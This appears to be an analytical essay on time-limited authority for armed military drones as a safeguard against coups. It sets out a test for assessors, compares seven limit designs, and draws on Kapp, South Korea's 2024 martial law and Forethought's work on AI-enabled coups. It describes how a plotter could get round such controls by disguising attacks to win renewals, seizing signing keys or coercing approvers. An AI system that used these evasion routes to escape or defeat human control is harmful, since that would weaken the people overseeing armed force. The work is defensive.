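Zunes (2017) argues in *Civil Resistance Against Coups* that plotters who hold the government's buildings still need civil servants, local governments and the public in order to govern, and that they are most vulnerable in the first hours and days. In March 1920, right-wing plotters led by Wolfgang Kapp occupied Berlin while most of the German army supported them or stayed neutral. Up to 12 million workers went on strike, the banks refused to pay out money, and the plotters couldn't find secretaries to type their memos. They gave up after a few days. In 2015, a popular uprising in Burkina Faso also reversed a coup within days.

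*Electoral Reversals*, a study of elections after coups, notes that outside forces may be too slow to stop a rapid seizure of power, but that foreign donors have plenty of time to influence a new regime while it consolidates.

Courts are even slower. Their sentences may deter future plotters, but they come far too late to stop an attempt already under way. South Korea's martial law lasted about six hours, but the constitutional crisis lasted four months, until the Constitutional Court upheld Yoon's impeachment (Delury, 2025, *Separation of Powers Defeats Imperial Presidency in South Korea*). He was sentenced to life in prison for insurrection more than 14 months after the declaration. He appealed, and the next ruling is set for January 26, 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal*). Most of the generals and others convicted of important roles are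 also appealing, according to 한 (2026), in *[12·3 계엄 2년] '내란 우두머리' 1심 무기징역 윤석열…한덕수는 파기환송*.

Strikes, sanctions and trials need time to work, during which the plotter must be unable to crush his opponents. Forethought warns that sufficiently advanced AI could make strikes ineffective by replacing the strikers. Armed drones can't replace striking workers at a city's waterworks, but they can make it very dangerous to strike there. If the drones stop working after 24 hours, a plotter who wants to survive for a week has to last the other six days without them.

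A seizure of power takes hours or a few days, while lock-in takes weeks or longer. An expiry that comes too late to stop the seizure can therefore still help prevent lock-in.

### How to run the test

The assessor starts with the list of people who can set, load, renew and override each limit, and decides which of them belong to the plotter's circle. She should include everyone the plotter can order, appoint or dismiss. For example, an assessor would have been wrong to count either President Yoon's defense minister or the former head of the Defense Counterintelligence Command as a check on him. The appeal court that ruled on the Pyongyang drone flights also sentenced both of them, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026).

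She then gives the plotter the best start the rules allow. He has just received a renewal, so his grant has its full 24 hours left. The batteries are full and he hasn't used any of his cumulative cap.

Residual time begins only when people outside the circle withdraw their consent, and they may not notice the plot at once. If they take *u* hours to notice, and residual time is *R*, the drones can attack for at most

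*T* = *u* + *R*

Suppose the colonel starts his coup at 06:00 on Monday and the approver hears about it at 07:00 on Tuesday, an hour after signing the next renewal. The drones can then attack until 06:00 on Wednesday, 48 hours in total, although no grant lasted longer than 24 hours. If the colonel describes his attacks as an operation against terrorists instead of announcing the coup on television, he might get several renewals before the approver finds out.

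The assessor also has to map where the drones can reach. If the last approved grant covers a 10 km radius around the colonel's base, and the capital's centre is 20 km away, his drones can't attack anything there, even without a home exclusion zone. A patient plotter would first ask for a 30 km radius and give a plausible reason, such as an exercise. The assessor should therefore use the widest area that an honest approver might sign. With the 8 km exclusion zone in place, that leaves about 2,626 square kilometres open to attack. She should mark parliament, the ministries, the broadcasters, the power stations and the bases of loyal troops on the map, because the total area reveals little about which of them he can hit.

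Next she removes one safeguard at a time and repeats the calculation. If the residual time goes from 24 hours to unlimited when a single officer changes sides, the arrangement depends entirely on that officer.

She can check the results on a test range with real drones that carry no warheads. The approvers refuse the next renewal, and she records when the last drone stops accepting targets. A separate team then plays the plotter and has a week to keep the drones working, using only the powers that the colonel's circle holds. The colonel shouldn't pick the team, since he might prefer people who will fail.

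### Forty drones under seven designs

The table applies the test to the colonel's hypothetical force. It assumes that no recall signal gets through, that fuel and ammunition don't run out, and that the colonel keeps at least one helper who can load grants.

| Design | Residual time | What must also be true | One failure that undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colonel sets every limit | Unbounded | Nothing | None needed |
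| 24-hour maximum, and he renews alone | Unbounded | Nothing | None needed |
| 72 hours in any 14 days for the whole force, and he renews alone | At most 72 hours in each period, repeating | Someone outside his circle keeps the count | His staff take over the count |
| Outside renewal of 24-hour grants, with none in reserve | At most 24 hours | The approver refuses once the plot is known | The approver signs |
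| Outside renewal of 6-hour grants, with none in reserve | At most 6 hours | The approver refuses once the plot is known | The approver signs |
| Home exclusion zone | Zero inside the zone; outside it, whatever the other rules allow | Every drone carries the zone and knows its position | Someone shrinks the zone or falsifies the position |
| Tamper evidence alone | Unbounded but visible | Inspectors look and report what they find | The report goes only to the colonel |

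If the colonel has a 12-hour reserve, six hours become 18. For short grants, the reserve can matter more than the grant.

Combining the designs helps less than a reader may infer from the table, because several of them can fail together. If outside renewal and the home exclusion zone each fail 10% of the time, independently, both fail 1% of the time. But if one office holds the signing key for the software that enforces both, and the plotter has a 5% chance of getting that key, both fail about 6% of the time. The assessor should therefore look closely at any key, clock or office that appears in more than one row.

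### Which designs could prevent the seizure

The home exclusion zone is the only design in the table that works from the first minute, so it has the best chance of preventing a seizure of power. It protects the buildings a plotter needs in order to look like the winner. A limit on how many drones can operate at once can also help, because 10 drones are less frightening than 40.

Outside renewal mainly prevents lock-in. With six-hour grants, the drones might have stopped partway through the Turkish coup attempt, but they would have had time to attack South Korea's parliament. Outside renewal protects better against a seizure if the approver also controls where the drones may operate. An approver who refuses to let a grant cover the capital may prevent a coup without knowing that anyone planned one.

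The 72-hour cap is weaker, because all but the longest attempts in the earlier table ended within 72 hours. Once the drones reach the cap, they are idle for 11 days. If Yoon had started using such a force on 3 December, it would have stopped on 6 December and could have resumed on 17 December. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, which suspended his powers. The pause would have been just long enough for the Assembly to do this, provided that it could still vote after 72 hours of attacks.

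Tamper evidence helps against lock-in, and sometimes against the seizure as well, but only if another command can shut the charging stations within hours.

Singh's findings suggest that simply publicizing an expiry time could make it more effective. Officers who see armed drones over the capital may conclude that the plotter has won. If they know that the drones will stop by the next morning unless a judge in another city signs a renewal, they have a reason to wait before joining him. An enemy could exploit this information too, so a government might publish only the maximum expiry time for domestic use.

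### The cost in a war

In a 30-hour blackout, 6-hour grants would leave the drones idle for 24 hours, while 24-hour grants would leave them idle for 6. A force would also have to renew 6-hour grants 1,460 times a year, compared with 365 times for 24-hour grants. If a decision takes six hours and loading takes one, the colonel would have to request each 6-hour renewal before the current grant began.

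Six-hour grants therefore make sense only at home, and only with an approver who can decide in about an hour. Abroad, 24-hour grants with a small reserve are more realistic, and some missions need longer.

The limits also disarm the forces that might resist the plotter. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, argues that a plotter could win with a loyal 10% of military AI systems if the other 90% did nothing in a crisis. Drones do nothing once they lose their authority, so if the approvers are in hiding and every grant lapses, a plotter with a few tank crews may face an army whose drones won't take off.

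The assessor should therefore run the test for the defenders too. One remedy is to let the approvers renew grants for loyal units while refusing the plotter's. This needs separate grants for each unit and a transmitter that the plotter doesn't control. An approver could also use this power to arm one side in a political dispute, so selective renewal should require more than one approver.

### If the plotter wins before the drones stop

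A plotter who takes the capital in 12 hours still has 12 hours left on a 24-hour grant. He can use that time to dismiss the approvers, appoint friends and announce new rules, and fewer people can stop him than before the coup.

But announcing new rules does not change the drones. Suppose a new approver's key takes *W* hours to become valid. The plotter then has to hold on without the drones for

*G* = *W* − *R*

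If the software imposes a 30-day wait from the start of the coup and residual time is 24 hours, *G* is 29 days. Kapp lasted less than a week, even though most of the German army supported him or stayed neutral. A stronger ruler might well survive for 29 days with ordinary troops, but he would have to keep them loyal, and his opponents could organize strikes and seek help abroad.

The calculation fails if he doesn't have to replace anyone. He might arrest the existing approvers and force them to sign, or seize the office that holds the software key and remove the wait. *W* then becomes the time he needs to reach those people, which could be an hour if they all work near parliament. The assessor should measure this time too. Keeping the approvers and the two halves of the software key in different cities, under different guards, makes it longer.

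The plotter may not need to threaten the approvers, who face the same choice as the officers Singh interviewed. A judge who sees him on every television channel may decide that he has won and that refusing would only endanger her family. All the approvers may reason this way at once, so their loyalties are less independent than they looked in peacetime. Giving them a private line to one another would help, since each could learn whether the others were still refusing.

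A ruler whom the army and the public accept can eventually buy new drones without these limits. The limits therefore delay such a ruler, and the delay is useful only if someone is willing to act during it.

### Signs that a limit does not bind

An assessor often has to judge an arrangement before anyone has tested it in a crisis. South Korea's courts have documented several signs to look for. Yoon was supposed to let his cabinet deliberate before he declared martial law. He called 11 members to his office, and several testified that he only informed them of his decision. Nine others got no call or heard too late. He then falsified the official proclamation to hide the lapse, and later destroyed it. ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports that his seven-year sentence for these and related offences is now final.

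The cabinet looked like an outside approver on paper. In practice the president chose its members, decided which of them to call, and could go ahead without a vote. Similar signs in a drone force don't prove that anyone is plotting. They are evidence that a plotter would meet little resistance:

- The approvers learn of a grant after it has taken effect, or the paperwork carries an earlier date than the log.
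- Nobody can name a grant that ended while the commander still wanted it, and nobody has sent the approvers a flawed request to see whether they would refuse it.
- The rule sets a minimum duration, or refers to what the commander intends, and contains no number that he cannot change.
- After a refusal, the commander takes the same request to someone else or issues a new grant under another name.
- His requests grow without a military reason. The area now includes the capital, or drones that belong at the border have moved to a base near parliament.
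- He leaves the approvers' posts empty or fills them with temporary appointees whom he can dismiss.
- Waivers last longer than the grants they were meant to rescue.
- The unit that flies the drones also sets their clocks, updates the software that checks the limits, or keeps the only copy of the log.
- The commander chooses which drones the assessor may examine, knows the date of her visit, and receives her report before anyone else does.
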